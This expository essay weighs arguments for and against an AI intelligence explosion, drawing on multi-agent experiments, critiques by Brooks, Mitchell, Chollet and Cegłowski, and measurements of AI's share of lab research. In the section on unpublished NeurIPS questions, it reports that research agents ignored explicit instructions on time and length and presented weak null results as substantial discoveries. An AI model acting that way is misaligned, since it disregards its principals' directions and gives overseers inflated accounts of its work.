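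In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) reviewed how much additional agents help to solve harder problems and concluded that they add much more speed than ability. On hard problems, the gains often shrink very quickly as the number of agents grows, and they may stop altogether. Forecasts of an intelligence explosion assume far larger gains from running many AI researchers at once. Unless agents become much better at dividing up problems, Naam found it hard to see even billions of copies of today's models making repeated breakthroughs on the hardest ones. He acknowledged that he had less experimental data than he would have liked, and his comparison extends the observed trends to a billion agents.

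Several experiments support his conclusion. In *Do More Agents Help?*, Lin (2026) compared six multi-agent systems with a single agent, all using the same tools and GPT-4.1, a model from 2025. On average across ten benchmarks, at most one of the six beat the single agent. The other five trailed it by 2.6 to 11.3 percentage points and offered worse value for money. NTT Research's *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?* describes a game in which each agent sees only part of a hidden flag and the group must identify its country. Accuracy peaked with 16 agents and then declined, because extra agents could strengthen support for a wrong answer as well as the right one.

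In Vals AI's tests, only GPT-6 Sol's team at medium effort scored significantly higher than the same model alone. GPT-6 Sol scored even higher working alone at maximum effort, but this cost more and took three times as long. Teams did not always save time. Claude Opus 5.5 usually used its assistants in successive groups of builders and testers, and at maximum effort its team took more than twice as long as the model alone.

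### Problems that only a team solved

Agents that share discoveries while they work can do considerably better. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) tested this on ARC-AGI-3, the latest version of Chollet's puzzle test, in which players must work out the rules and goal of an unfamiliar game by playing it. All the agents were copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, with no leader or assigned roles. They had to start with different approaches and record their findings and failures in a shared log. Their instructions let them adopt another agent's approach only after it had produced a clearly better result.

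Across 25 games, teams of five completed every level in 8.0% of trials. When five agents worked separately, at least one of them succeeded 2.2% of the time, and it took 33 separate agents to match the team. In one game, a single agent failed all 64 trials, but teams of five succeeded in 65% of theirs. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because even if a single agent's true success rate were 4.6%, about the highest plausible rate after 64 failures, at least one of five separate attempts would succeed only about 21% of the time.

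This is a limited exception to Naam's conclusion. The teams completed only four of the 25 games in any trial. Separate agents did better than teams when each agent could produce fewer than about 400,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that models write, because coordination used up part of the teams' effort. On a test of computer tasks where agents could not reliably tell whether they were making progress, a team of two did no better than two separate attempts. The main comparison was with agents that each had to discover everything for themselves, so it does not show whether five communicating agents are better than one agent that can make five times as many moves and remember them all.

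The same method also improved on human work. Over 96 hours, four copies of GPT-5.6 Sol built a 1,957-byte program that recognises handwritten digits with 99.4% accuracy. The smallest version by a human was 2,461 bytes, and the smallest by a separate agent was 3,160. As in the games, the agents could measure whether a change had helped.

Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* reports another favourable result, in which a team of Claude models outperformed a single Claude Opus 4 by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal test of research tasks. Some of the largest team projects are harder to interpret because they don't compare the team with a single agent. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into machine instructions, for about $20,000. It had 100,000 lines of code and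 could build the core of the Linux operating system. Wesley's *Autonomous Mathematical Discovery in an Open-World Multi-Agent Environment* (2026) reports new results on five mathematical problems from agents that chose their own research directions and built up a shared literature.

The most famous result from a large group of agents is a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids, can break down in finite time. The problem had been open for about 90 years when OpenAI published its solution in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). According to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026), the work took 10,000 agents 88 hours, or about a century of agent time. OpenAI used an internal model, so it is unclear how much of the result came from the number of agents and how much from a better model.

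On ARC-AGI-3, a better model has mattered far more than a larger team. Park and colleagues note that newer models such as GPT-6 Astra succeed easily on the test their teams mostly failed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% for that model on a separate set of games. In Vinge's terms, rewiring the dog helped developers more than running several dogs together. The economist Noah Smith, who published Naam's review on his blog, was unsure how much the limits of parallel agents mattered while models were still improving so steadily.

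## Mistaking performance for competence, and words with many meanings

Brooks focused more on why people expect superintelligence than on whether it is possible. He argued in 2015, and again in 2017, that when people see a machine do something impressive, they assume it has the broader competence they would expect of a person who did the same thing. If he is right, some of the confidence in a coming intelligence explosion comes from the way people judge each other rather than from evidence about machines.

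### From one photograph to a general mind

Brooks distinguished performance, which is doing one task well, from competence, the wider understanding we assume in a person who does it well. Boing Boing describes his example of a program that identifies a photograph of people playing frisbee in a park. A person who can do this could also tell you that someone threw the disc, that it probably isn't raining, and that the players could use a plastic plate instead but not a brick. When we hear that a program has labelled the photograph, we credit it with the same knowledge. That makes it easy to suppose that a bigger program would understand even more.

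But a program can apply the label without any of this knowledge. If it is trained on captioned photographs, it only has to find features that tend to go with the word "frisbee", such as a small disc, raised arms and grass. It can be right nearly every time without connecting the disc with throwing. *Word meaning in minds and machines* (2020) reports that one captioning program described ordinary pictures of suitcases well, but described a picture of a blue car with its bonnet open as a car with a suitcase on top.

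The same mistake can affect business plans. In 2011 IBM's program Watson beat the best human players of *Jeopardy!*, a television quiz. Brooks (2025) recalls that IBM was soon planning a "physician's assistant" based on Watson, which the *New York Times* reported might be available in as little as 18 months. A person who knew as much as Watson seemed to know would make a promising medical student. Doctors and health executives began asking Brooks about the future of medicine, but the upheaval they expected did not come.

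In his 2015 essay, Brooks said that people who fear runaway AI wrongly treat one capability as interchangeable with another. He compared them to someone who sees more efficient combustion engines and concludes that warp drives will arrive soon.

In linguistics, Noam Chomsky popularized a different meaning of "competence" in the 1960s. He used it for a speaker's knowledge of a language, and "performance" for what the speaker manages to say or understand on a particular occasion, perhaps while tired or distracted. Most English speakers cannot follow "The mouse the cat the dog chased caught escaped", although it obeys the same rules as "The cat the dog chased escaped". They know the grammar but run out of memory. Chomsky was concerned with performance that makes people look less able than they are, and Brooks with the opposite problem in machines.

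### How "learning" changes its meaning

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, called words such as "learning", "thinking" and "intelligence" suitcase words, because each packs many meanings together. Boing Boing's account of Brooks's 2017 essay uses chess to show the trouble this causes. If the rules change slightly, someone who has learned to play chess well will probably still play well, but a program that plays superbly may fail.

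The suitcase word "learn" makes this difference easy to overlook. Someone might reason that a program has learned chess, that whoever learns a game can adapt to a variation of it, and that the program can therefore adapt. The first premise is true of machine learning and the second of human learning, but no single meaning of "learn" makes both true.

The word "learn" is ambiguous even within machine learning, because it can refer to the training method or to the finished program. DeepMind used one method, MuZero, to master Go, chess and shogi, but trained a separate network for each game. "AI learns three games" therefore describes the method fairly but would mislead readers about any one of the networks. Wladawsky-Berger (2024), summarising a talk in which Brooks went over his 2017 essay, quotes him as blaming researchers, and especially their press offices. Brooks says they announce progress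 on one instance of a broad concept, and headlines then keep the broad word and drop the detail.

The most important suitcase word in the explosion argument is "intelligence". *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) criticises an equation involving intelligence and optimization power, both terms Bostrom used, for assuming that a single number can measure each. This assumption looks less arbitrary now that one number summarises language models' test scores fairly well. But that number doesn't directly measure skill at designing better machines, and calling both test performance and design skill "intelligence" makes it easy to infer the second from the first without evidence.

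### Magic and exponentials

Performance and suitcase words account for two of the seven errors in Brooks's 2017 essay. The full list is:

1. People overestimate the effects of a technology in the short run and underestimate them in the long run.
2. They treat a technology whose limits they do not know as if it were magic.
3. They mistake performance for competence.
4. They use suitcase words that blur different abilities together.
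5. They assume that exponential growth will continue.
6. They imagine, as Hollywood films do, that one invention will suddenly arrive in an otherwise unchanged world.
7. They expect new technology to spread much faster than it does.

The error about magic is named after the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke's remark that any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic. If nobody knows the limits of a future AI, a believer can answer every objection by supposing that the AI would overcome it, and no observation could prove the believer wrong. Brooks illustrates unknown limits with Isaac Newton, who spent half his working life on alchemy because he did not know that chemistry cannot change the nucleus of an atom.

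This is a good warning against confident predictions, but it applies to sceptics too. Physicists have since made gold from other metals in nuclear reactions, so the alchemists' goal was possible and only their method was wrong. Some claims about superintelligence can also be tested. Nobody can check today whether a superintelligence could talk its way out of any prison, but we can check whether AI systems do a given share of a laboratory's research by a given date, or whether a self-improvement loop doubles its output in weeks, as Graves expected.

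Brooks explained why the exponential growth described by Moore's law lasted so long. In the 1960s, computer chips used electric currents many orders of magnitude larger than physics required to tell a 1 from a 0, so engineers could keep halving them. Robots lack that room for improvement, because their motors are already fairly close to the physical limits on force and energy. Growth can also stop when people no longer need more. Boing Boing gives the example of storage on mobile phones, which grew exponentially until a phone could hold a typical user's music and photographs, then levelled off.

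A limit is very hard to predict from the early part of a curve. Suppose one quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year. Another grows almost identically at first but can never exceed 1,000. After n years it is 1,000 × 2^n ÷ (999 + 2^n).

| Years | Unlimited doubling | Growth with a ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 |
| 7 | 128 | 114 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 |

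After five years the two quantities differ by only 3%, which ordinary measurement errors could hide. So Brooks is right that a rising curve doesn't show that growth will continue. But it doesn't show that growth is about to stop either, and superintelligence doesn't require endless growth. If 100 on this scale were the best human performance, both quantities would pass it during the seventh year.

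The objection also works better against people who extrapolate a trend than against Good, who gave a reason for expecting acceleration. A critic of Good has to show what is wrong with that reason.

### Mitchell's four fallacies

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, developed the same kind of critique further. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), she blamed four fallacies for AI research's repeated swings between great optimism and disappointment.

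The first is the belief that narrow and general intelligence lie on a continuum, so that every advance is a step towards general AI. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this the first-step fallacy. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the Moon.

Mitchell's examples of supposed first steps toward general-purpose AI included Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov at chess in 1997, and GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI. Deep Blue's methods did not lead to general-purpose AI, but researchers built today's general-purpose systems by enlarging models like GPT-3 and training them further. People could not tell which of the two was a step toward general-purpose AI from impressive performance alone.

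The second fallacy is to assume that the same tasks are easy or hard for people and machines. In 2016 Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, suggested that AI could soon automate almost any mental task that takes a person less than a second. Mitchell replied that walking through a crowd feels effortless only because we are unaware of how much our brains are doing. Mitchell's point has held up well for physical work. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, points out that four-year-olds can open unfamiliar doors in houses they have never visited, which humanoid robots still cannot do. But because mach«abilities» are uneven in this way, a machine might become a brilliant researcher before it can tidy a room, and that would be enough for the explosion argument.

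Mitchell took the third fallacy, "wishful mnemonics", from the computer scientist Drew McDermott. In 1976 McDermott complained that a researcher who names part of a program "UNDERSTAND" may fool other people and himself. He recommended calling it "G0034" and seeing whether anyone still believed it understood anything. Mitchell applied this to the names of tests. When programs outscored people on benchmarks with "question answering" or "reading comprehension" in their titles, headlines said that computers were getting better than humans at reading. But the benchmarks tested only very limited versions of these skills, and programs could often find the right answers through statistical shortcuts.

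The fourth fallacy is that intelligence is all in the brain. Mitchell, like Chollet, doubted that a mind can be separated from its body.

### When the inference runs the other way

Brooks and Mitchell give good reasons to distrust an inference from success at one task to broader competence, but they do not show that its conclusion is false. Suppose we think there is a 20% chance that a given person or machine has a certain kind of understanding, and that those with it pass a particular test 95% of the time. If people without it pass only 5% of the time, a pass raises the probability to 83% for a person. If machines without it pass 80% of the time by using shortcuts, a pass raises the probability to only 23% for a machine.

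The pass is now nearly worthless as evidence of understanding, but it is not evidence against it either. To conclude that the machine lacks understanding, we need a different kind of evidence, such as the suitcase on top of the car.

The diagnosis also cannot explain where the explosion argument came from. Good published it in 1965, when no computer played chess as well as a strong amateur, so a machine's impressive performance can hardly have misled him. Other people may believe his conclusion for bad reasons, but that does not affect his argument.

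We can make the opposite mistake when a machine fails at something easy. Mitchell returned to the subject in *Jagged Intelligence*, in The Yale Review, which describes how Apple researchers added irrelevant details to simple arithmetic problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The kiwis' size doesn't affect the total, which is 190. Details like this made several models perform much worse.

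AI systems have now proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. We would doubt that a student confused by the small kiwis was ready for advanced mathematics, but drawing the same conclusion about a model assumes that machine abilities go together as human abilities do. In Chomsky's terms, a failure on one wording may be a lapse in performance by a system that can solve the problem when someone words it differently, though the lapse still matters to anyone who has to rely on the answer.

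Brooks came close to this opposite mistake himself when he wrote, in *Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence*, that language models "cannot reason at all", because they don't do what people do when they reason. But "reasoning" is a suitcase word too. It can mean the human process, or reaching conclusions that a person could reach only by that process, and a machine might reach those conclusions without using the human process. In 2025 Brooks suggested that the models often, in effect, look up an answer among their billions of training examples. This may explain many good answers, but it cannot explain the AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, which Aaronson reported in November 2026, because nobody had proved the result before.

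### Systems that perform well on thousands of tasks

When Brooks wrote his essays, an impressive program usually did one thing, but a language model can do thousands. If competence means being able to do a wide range of related tasks, then performing well on enough of them amounts to competence. In the example of the machine, each pass multiplies the odds of understanding by 95/80, or about 1.19. Ten passes would raise the probability from 20% to 58%, and thirty would raise it to 98%. This holds only if the tests are independent. If a single shortcut, such as having seen the answers, gets the machine through all thirty, passing them all is no more evidence of understanding than passing one.

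Mitchell wrote that one skill often predicts similar skills in people but not in AI. This is hard to reconcile with the strong correlations Ilić and Gignac found between benchmarks, unless we separate two kinds of prediction. A model's score on one test is a good guide to how it will rank against other models on another test, but a much poorer guide to whether it can do what a person with the same score could do. As Mitchell points out, the makers of human exams assume that candidates have not memorised large parts of the internet.

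Inframethodology's *Performance and Competence* gives an example from university teaching. Its author had ChatGPT write an ethnographer's account of long observation, detailed field notes and recorded conversations, all of them invented. A student who could describe her methods that well would probably have known how to use them.

Programming offers the best recent evidence, because researchers can check the same piece of work in several ways. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from real open-source software. For each problem, a model has to change the code so that it passes tests the model cannot see. Developers used the benchmark as a standard measure until February 2026, when OpenAI explained in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) why it had stopped reporting scores. By then the best score was 80.9%.

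The benchmark had two faults, which distorted scores in opposite directions. Every leading model that OpenAI examined could reproduce some original solutions or details of the problems, evidently because they were in its training data. GPT-5.2 reproduced an original fix exactly from one short hint. This prior exposure made the models look better at unfamiliar problems than they were.

But OpenAI also had engineers examine 138 problems that one of its models often failed, and they found that 59.4% were flawed. Some tests rejected working solutions because they required a function with a particular name that the instructions didn't mention. The flawed problems make up about 16% of the benchmark, so some of the models' apparent failures were due to faulty tests.

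A code change that works may still not be good enough to use. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from the coding company Cognition that tests whether a software project's maintainers would accept, or "merge", a change. Maintainers helped write 150 tasks and decided which faults would make them reject a change. A change with any of these faults scores zero, and other changes gain marks for quality. In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on all the tasks but only 13.4% on the hardest 50.

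In one task, Claude Opus 4.8 had to write a single function to handle every warning a program prints. When a warning had several lines, it consistently sent the first line through the new function and the rest directly to the error output. The warning looked right, so ordinary tests could miss the problem. But if someone later changed where the function sends its output, the lines would end up in different places, which an experienced programmer would be expected to foresee.

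Cognition launched a new version, FrontierCode 2.0, in October 2026. Anthropic's November 2026 announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on it, the best result in the company's comparison. The score shows that a model can produce working code much more reliably than it can do a programmer's whole job, which is the kind of gap Brooks described. It does not show how far the model is from human ability, because maintainers also reject work by people who are new to a project. If the new version keeps the original scoring rules, the score also does not mean that maintainers would reject half the changes, because an acceptable change can still lose marks.

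Practical use can hide the gap between performance and competence when people make up for what a machine cannot do. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis sometimes sent requests to remote staff to confirm what to do at traffic lights that had gone dark. The requests piled up, and waiting cars blocked junctions. On an ordinary day, passengers would not have noticed the remote help.

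In 2018 Brooks made his criticism testable by setting four goals, which *Bootstrapping Developmental AIs* (2023) quotes: the object recognition of a two-year-old, the language understanding of a four-year-old, the dexterity of a six-year-old and the social understanding of an eight-year-old. Without fixed goals, a critic could always define competence as whatever machines have not yet managed. Language models now handle far more complicated language than a four-year-old can, while robot hands with fingers have improved very slowly. The goals are good tests of whether a machine has the understanding we expect in a person. They are less useful for judging Good's argument, because a machine could have clumsy hands and poor social understanding and still be very good at designing AI.

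## Whether general ability includes the ability to design better AI

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that surpasses people at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so he concluded that such a machine could design better machines. This follows from his definition, but it is little help in judging a real system, because we would have to check whether the system designs AI better than people do before we could say that it meets the definition.

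Machines that fall short of the definition matter more because they come first. A machine with the abilities of an average adult in every field could not design a better machine, since the average adult can't either. A machine with uneven abilities might program brilliantly but be unable to identify which experiments are worth running, and a high average benchmark score would not reveal this weakness.

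Good's definition also leaves out groups of people. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) quotes it as comparing the machine with "any man, however clever". But companies with large staffs design advanced AI systems, using chips, software and research from many more people outside. A machine could be better than each of these people and still achieve less than all of them together. Running thousands of copies of the machine would narrow the gap, but only if the copies worked together well.

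### Chollet's argument from history

Chollet based an argument on this gap. Mind Matters' *Software pioneer says general superhuman artificial intelligence is very unlikely* quotes his claim that a single human brain, on its own, cannot design an intelligence greater than itself. He called this "a purely empirical statement", since billions of people have lived and none has done it. Because he thought only civilisation as a whole could create superhuman AI, he concluded that such AIs would be no more able than we are to develop an AI greater than themselves.

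The billions of failures are weaker evidence than they sound, because almost all of those people lived before there were computers, and few of the rest ever tried. If n independent attempts have all failed, we can be 95% confident that the chance of success on each was below about 3 ÷ n. For ten billion attempts, that limit is roughly one in three billion, but if only 3,000 people have seriously tried, it is one in a thousand. Past failures are also weak evidence about what someone could do with better computers and more knowledge, just as the failures before 1900 did not show that the Wright brothers would be unable to build an aeroplane.

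The more important step is from people to machines, and Yudkowsky spelled out its assumptions in his reply for MIRI. Human brains did not evolve to build AI, and with their particular size and design they can do it only if enough of them cooperate for long enough with enough tools. A machine might have a larger, faster brain that connects directly to its own programmable hardware and specialises in programming, so the number of people the task requires is a poor guide to the number of machines.

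Yudkowsky argued that to rule out such a machine, Chollet would need a general rule that no single agent can get much further alone on a problem civilisation has put great effort into. Deep Blue was already a counterexample in chess. Yudkowsky asked what makes designing AI a special case.

One plausible answer is that Deep Blue needed nothing from the world except its opponent's moves, whereas designing AI takes experiments on large numbers of expensive chips. Cegłowski's Idle Words talk made a similar point using *Gilligan's Island*, an American television comedy about castaways who never manage to build a boat, even though one of them is a brilliant scientist. He said that Intel's best chip designers, if stuck on a desert island, would need centuries to start making microchips again. This is a good argument against a mind that starts with nothing, but an AI system at a technology company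 has the company's computers, code and research papers from its first day, much as a new employee does.

Chollet accepted that AIs would contribute to civilisation and that civilisation would use them to build better AIs. Yudkowsky objected that this assumes each AI can contribute only a little. Neither could measure that contribution in 2017, but we can now ask how much of the work of building the next model the current one does. If a model ever did nearly all of that work, it would hardly matter whether we credited civilisation or the model.

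### Brain surgery and retraining

Cegłowski had a different objection. He said a sudden takeoff requires some feature of the AI that it can optimise repeatedly to get better at improving itself, and he doubted that minds have such a feature. He could not find the part of his brain that is good at neurosurgery, operate on it, and repeat the procedure until he was the greatest neurosurgeon who had ever lived. Brains are too interconnected for that, and he thought AI might well be the same. He also imagined a joke-telling robot that helps with its own redesign, recompiles itself repeatedly over a weekend, and on Monday tells the researchers a joke so funny that they die laughing, a story meant to mock the idea of a sudden takeoff.

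Cegłowski was right that developers do not make a trained network smarter by correcting its parameters by hand. He allowed one exception, retraining on more data, but that exception covers most of AI development. Every new model comes from a training process, and developers can change the data, the training code, and the tasks on which the model practises, testing each change in a small experiment first. An AI that could do this work could train a successor more capable than itself, even if it could not improve itself by editing its own parameters.

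Current models already help in this way. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, note that in July 2026 OpenAI advertised how its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later stages of training a smaller model, Luna, and saved researchers several weeks. They add that OpenAI's 81-page technical document on the models does not mention this.

Cegłowski's objection still counts against the weekend scenario. A program that edits its own code can be running again within minutes, but a new model can't run until it has been trained, which takes time and a great deal of computing power. AI systems could therefore improve AI by designing their successors without causing a sudden jump, and whether progress accelerates depends on much more than the designer's skill.

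He also doubted that an intelligent machine would bother to improve itself. He said the smartest person he had ever met was a roommate who spent his days smoking marijuana and playing World of Warcraft. That is a fair reply to the view that intelligence brings ambition, but AI companies now assign their models to improve AI, and the models don't have to be ambitious to do that work.

### Programs that rewrite their own code

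Some systems do modify themselves. An AI agent is a language model plus an ordinary program that gives the model tools and instructions and carries out the model's actions. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Kirgis and colleagues include in a survey of such experiments, coding agents rewrite this program. Each new agent is kept or discarded based on its scores on two programming benchmarks, SWE-bench and Polyglot. The agents that are kept form a branching archive, so the search can return to an earlier version when a series of changes brings no improvement.

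Agents of this kind have a part that they can find, change and test, which Cegłowski thought was missing. But they don't change the language model, and some of the search procedure stays fixed too. Better tools and instructions can bring out more of a model's ability, though presumably only up to a point, after which further progress needs a better model.

Other experiments automate the search for better ways to train models. Autoresearch, by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, repeatedly edits the training code of a small language model and keeps the edits that improve a fixed measure of error or efficiency. The company Prime Intellect ran a large automated search for faster ways to train a model about the size of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and reported beating its human baseline. In a third experiment, agents working in parallel looked for ways to train a strong model under the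 supervision of a weaker one and, in a limited comparison, did better than human researchers had. AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, applies the same approach more widely. A language model proposes changes to an algorithm, a program scores them, and the best ones become the starting point for more changes. AlphaEvolve has improved on earlier solutions to mathematical and computing problems.

All of these systems depend on an automatic score, which can be misleading. Suppose an agent has an even chance of solving each of 100 problems, and it tries 20 changes that make no difference. The best of the 20 will typically appear to raise its score by about nine percentage points through luck alone. A system that keeps the winner and repeats the process can collect useless changes while its score appears to climb. AIDE², an experiment by the company Weco, guards against this by testing changes to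 its agents' tools and instructions on separate benchmarks.

Even when the score is accurate, people have already made the most difficult choice by deciding that training speed or a programming benchmark is worth improving, and that a better score will mean a better system.

### How much of the code AI writes

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* broadly divides the work of building an AI model into engineering and research. Engineering includes writing code, setting up the computer systems and overseeing the training. Research includes deciding what to try. Anthropic's figures for engineering have risen quickly. Salvaggio reports that in May 2026 the company said Claude had written 80% of the code merged into its software. A securities filing in October, described by the news site Infobae, put Claude's share of code contributions in September at over 90%.

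These percentages are easy to misread. Suppose an engineer used to write 100 lines of code a day. If she still writes them and Claude adds 900 lines of charts and small tools she could have done without, Claude has written 90% of the code, but her main work goes no faster. If Claude instead writes 90 of the original 100 lines, it may free most of her day. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, warned of this on its blog in 2025. It estimated that engineers would probably become less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of low-value code.

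Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports OpenAI figures showing that the company's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They handled 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex programming tasks on inference (running a model after training). So the agents are uneven even within engineering, and one of their weaknesses is in software that AI companies depend on.

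### The research that Claude leads

Anthropic has also tried to measure AI's share of research and development as a whole. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents this share as one of three figures that would let the public follow what happens inside AI companies. Campbell (2026) reported the main result in September in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

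The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, internal messages and other documents for July 2026, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed. A separate copy of Claude graded the results on an Epoch AI scale similar to the one used for self-driving cars. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where no person is involved. The levels between them progress through assistance and collaboration to AL4, where AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

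In August 2026 Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, and AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of it. None of the work that Anthropic measured reached AL5.

An obvious weakness of this measurement is that Claude is both measuring and being measured, and a model that overrates AI's contribution would inflate the result. If the bias were the same in both months, it would distort the 26% more than the direction of change, and a rise from under 1% is large. The figure also counts work without measuring how much depends on it. Claude could lead 99% of all tasks while a person still made the few decisions that determined what the next model would be like. Nor does the figure show how much faster the company's research goes as a result, and Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence on that from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic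 in October 2026* (2026).

OpenAI describes a similar division of labour. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

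### Research questions from unpublished papers

Most tests of AI research use tasks with a clear measure of success. Kirgis and colleagues wanted to know what agents would do with questions without one. They found two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public, so an agent could not look up the answers. They gave an agent the central question of each paper and asked it to write a paper good enough for a top conference. The researchers who had spent months on the same question then graded the agent's work as if reviewing it for the conference.

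The agent was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, running in a program called OpenClaw. For each question, it had six days, $3,000 for model use, additional computing credit, its own machine and internet access. One question was about "personas" and the other was about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data.

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
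| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |

Both papers were clear rejections. The agents did all the engineering without human help, understood the questions, and proposed directions much like those the human researchers had taken. But they tested these directions on small datasets that they had picked by hand or made up, found no effect, and presented this as a substantial discovery.

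A negative result is weak evidence against a hypothesis if the experiment would probably have missed a real effect. Suppose a hypothesis has an even chance of being true, and an experiment would detect a real effect 30% of the time and report a false one 5% of the time. A negative result would lower the probability of the hypothesis only from 50% to 42%. If the experiment detected 95% of real effects, with the same false positive rate, a negative result would lower it to 5%. A good researcher who got a negative result from the weaker experiment would build a better one before giving up on the idea.

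The agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course after that, though they did abandon smaller dead ends. They rushed through the first exploration, ended with hours to spare, and spent less than half of the $3,000. They also ignored explicit instructions about how long to explore and how long the papers could be.

The agents' mistakes only partly fit Larson's claim that nobody knew how to program inference to the best explanation. The agents could suggest reasonable explanations, but they were poor at recognising when there was too little evidence to decide between them.

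This study has several limitations. It covers two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. Judgements about conference papers are also unreliable. When NeurIPS had two committees assess the same submissions, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. These doubts matter less when the scores are this low. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent program, nearly all the same faults appeared. Stronger models have come out since, and the researchers plan to test some of them.

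Salvaggio went further and wrote that, apart from the engineering, the models "failed spectacularly". He thinks copies of one model left to themselves will keep repeating the same ideas, like a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker. The reviewers gave the personas paper three out of four for originality, so a lack of new ideas was not its main problem.

### Judging results and choosing what to study

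AI systems are better at criticising research than at acting on the criticism. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) describes an automated reviewer based on o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025. It predicted acceptance decisions on papers with a balanced accuracy of 69%, compared with 66% for human reviewers in the NeurIPS experiment. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on accepted and rejected papers, so rejecting every paper would score 50%. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different sets of papers, and a committee's decisions can be wrong.

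The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues were also good critics of their own papers. The papers went through dozens of rounds of AI review, none of which recommended acceptance, and the reviews raised many of the problems that the human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats to their existing findings instead of starting again.

In newer tests, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found weaknesses in the models' judgement. Its best-known measurement is the "time horizon". METR gives models tasks that people have also done, rates each task by how long it took those people, and works out how long a task the models can complete. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* quotes METR's result for Claude Mythos Preview of "at least" 16 hours, which was close to the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks.

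Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated these measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), they added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially. The original chart had shown the length of tasks doubling every four months, or increasing eightfold in a year. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

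Designing a useful test is a good example of the skill in question, because the designer has to see what researchers don't yet know and would benefit from finding out. The result would be more informative with a comparison to tests proposed by METR's own staff, since their colleagues might reject many of those too. Still, it is striking that METR's staff accepted no tests from models that can work for hours on a programming task.

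This helps to explain why time horizons look so different inside AI companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared OpenAI's and Google's data on their own work with what METR's trend would predict for models of similar general ability. For the length of task that models complete 80% of the time, the prediction was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The exact ratios are doubtful because they depend on Naam's extrapolation and on several definitions of a task, but a gap that large is unlikely to come from definitions alone. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* provides similar evidence. In November 2026, Epoch tried six leading models on tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest values on Epoch's index of general ability.

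A model can lead in general ability without having every skill needed to design AI. Today's models write most of the code at one leading company, and they can improve a training procedure when a program scores the result. They can also suggest sensible hypotheses and find faults in a paper, but they are much weaker at deciding which questions matter, how strong the evidence needs to be, and when to abandon an approach.

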